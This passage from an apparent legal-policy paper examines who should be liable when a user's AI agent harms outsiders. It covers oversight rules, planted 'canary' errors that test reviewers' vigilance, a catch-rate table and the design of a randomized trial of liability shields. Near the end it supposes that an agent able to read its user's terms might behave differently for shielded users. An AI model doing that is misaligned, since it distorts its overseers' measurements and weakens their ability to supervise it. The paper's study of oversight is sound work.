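Mayrhofer starts from the *Learned Hand formula* to decide which possible measures are reasonable. Under this formula, someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. This is close to the checking rule for a user who bears all the harm. On the earlier figures, reasonable supervision would have included the $20 phone call to the manufacturer as well as opening the draft. Mayrhofer would demand more of wealthy market leaders than of small firms.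 She would also expect more from human review where people and the AI system consider different things, because a reviewer who judges as the system does will tend to make the same mistakes.

The EU's AI Act leaves much of this to the courts. Its human oversight rule, which doesn't apply yet, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "effectively", including by staying alert to automation bias. If courts read the rule weakly, a user could comply by attending a course. But in Skitka's experiment, teaching people about automation bias reduced only their commission errors, not their omission errors.

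Users can also supervise an agent without reading every draft. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each item would defeat the purpose of having the agent. They propose that she set rules beforehand, including when the agent must consult her, then inspect its work and revise the rules.

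A court could use this scheme to identify what went wrong. If Ruth had never restricted accusations against named businesses, the failure was in her instructions. If she had forbidden them and the agent sent one anyway, the provider is more likely at fault. If the log already contained similar accusations and she had never looked at it, she failed to inspect it. A statute should give users more credit for forbidding dangerous actions than for telling the agent to ask first, because "ask" rules gave the people in Yan's experiment little protection.

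Baum and colleagues also distinguish answering for harm from being at fault. In their view, a user must answer for what the agent did because she had the chance to take precautions, even if she did nothing wrong. A shield based on this distinction could free Ruth from paying damages but require her to give the wholesaler the agent's log and a written account of how she supervised it. This requirement would preserve some of the accountability that made people more careful in experiments and give the wholesaler evidence for a claim against the provider.

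A user's catch rate, the share of errors they notice, would be the most direct evidence of supervision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend *canaries*, known errors that an organisation plants in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices. Someone who approves everything will miss them all. But a handful of canaries is a poor basis for judging one person. If the pass mark were six out of ten, a user who catches 60% of errors on average would still fail about 37% of the time by chance. Users may also learn to spot the canaries and little else, and employers could use the results to rank staff. Canaries would work better as evidence in a user's favour than as a test the user must pass.

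Lastly, the statute could make the user prove that she supervised reasonably. German law does something similar for employers. They are liable for an assistant's wrongs only if they were at fault, but the law presumes they were unless they prove otherwise. Ruth holds the log, so she can show what she did more easily than the wholesaler can.

### How the choice changes with the catch rate

Suppose Ruth's agent makes 20 mistakes every three months, each of which would cost an outsider $400 if she missed it, and a total shield would reduce her catch rate by a quarter. The table shows the result for three starting catch rates. The last column gives the share of mistakes that the provider, if liable in her place, would have to eliminate to leave outsiders no worse off.

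| Ruth's catch rate while liable | Her catch rate with a total shield | Harm to outsiders before the shield | Harm to outsiders after it | Cut in mistakes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67.5% | $800 | $2,600 | 69% |
| 60% | 45% | $3,200 | $4,400 | 27% |
| 13.6% | 10.2% | $6,912 | $7,184 | 4% |

If Ruth catches 90% of mistakes, the shield more than triples the harm, and few providers could make up for that. She should stay liable, or have immunity only if she supervises reasonably. If she catches 13.6%, her checking prevents so little harm that even a slightly better agent would make up for her checking less. Moving most of the liability to the provider then makes sense, though she should stay liable for the limits she sets. If she catches 60%, the choice is closer. The loss of chance rule, with the provider liable for the rest, would give both Ruth and the provider a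 reason to take care.

The uniform fall of a quarter is an assumption. The fall would be smaller if the attention view is right, and could be much larger if the moral hazard view is. A low catch rate can also sometimes be improved. If a better approval screen could raise Ruth's catch rate from 13.6% to 60%, a legislature should consider requiring one before it stops relying on her to check.

### A trial of shielded and unshielded terms

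A government can't easily apply a different liability law to half of its small firms, but a contract can create a similar difference. An agent provider would recruit small firms and promise a randomly chosen half that a fund would pay any civil claim an outsider brought over the agent's actions, except claims over deliberate wrongdoing. The other firms would stay liable as usual. All the firms would have the same agent, approval screen and permissions. Researchers should randomize by firm rather than by employee, because colleagues would discuss their terms.

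Over a year, the agent would make perhaps twenty planted mistakes in each firm, separated by runs of good work. Software would block any planted message or order that a user approved, so that it harmed nobody. Ten of the mistakes would threaten outsiders, like the false accusation, and ten would threaten only the user, like an order for 400 brake pads. The shield covers only the first kind, so if it creates moral hazard, the catch rate should fall mainly for those. Paid reviewers should look for the mistakes beforehand, so that researchers can discard any that nobody could find.

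Users shouldn't learn which mistakes they missed until the trial is over. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed canary should trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. That may be sensible in a workplace, but in the trial it would make both groups more vigilant than ordinary users.

Researchers need about 173 independent planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Errors faced by the same user aren't independent, because some users are more careful than others. The standard correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per user and ρ measures how similar one user's results are to each other, from 0 to 1. With ten errors per user and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each group needs about 485 errors, or 49 users. Doubling the number of errors per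 user would only reduce that to 42 users, so it is usually better to recruit more firms than to plant more errors.

Smaller effects require much larger trials. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of errors users catch takes about 1,530 independent errors in each group. Trials must also be large when users catch few errors to begin with. If they catch only 13.6%, detecting a fall of a quarter, to 10.2%, takes about 1,420 independent errors in each group.

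### How the trial could mislead

The most likely problem is that users never read the terms. Few British consumers knew about the scam refund rule, and shop owners may know no more about a clause in a software contract. If the two groups then had similar catch rates, the trial would not show whether knowing about the shield affects vigilance. Half of each group could get a one-page explanation and a short quiz about who pays. Researchers should still compare all users by the terms they received. Dropping those who failed the quiz could leave two groups that differ in more than their terms, since people who read contracts carefully probably read drafts carefully too.

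The contractual promise also differs from Ruth's statute in two ways that could have opposite effects on vigilance. The fund compensates victims, so users may relax more than they would if the wholesaler had to bear the loss. But courts can still find users careless, and Eisenberg and Engel's results suggest that blame restrains people even when they don't have to pay.

Catch rates can mislead too. A user who rejects every draft catches every planted error, so researchers must also count the good drafts that users reject. If users in both groups learn to recognise planted mistakes, the difference between the groups will shrink even though real mistakes still get through. Cautious users may also drop out of the liable group for fear of a claim. Those who remain would then be less careful on average than the original group, which would make the shield look less harmful than it is.

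If the agent can read its user's terms, it may behave differently for shielded users, as Cullen's argument implies. Researchers would have to hide the terms from the agent, or they might mistake a change in its behaviour for a change in the user's.

Fixing the permissions lets researchers measure vigilance separately, but it hides any effect of the shield on what users delegate. In a second stage, users should choose their own permissions while researchers measure the total harm that would have reached outsiders. The second stage would still miss how a law changes what providers build and what insurers charge, because a few hundred firms on special terms are too few to change either.
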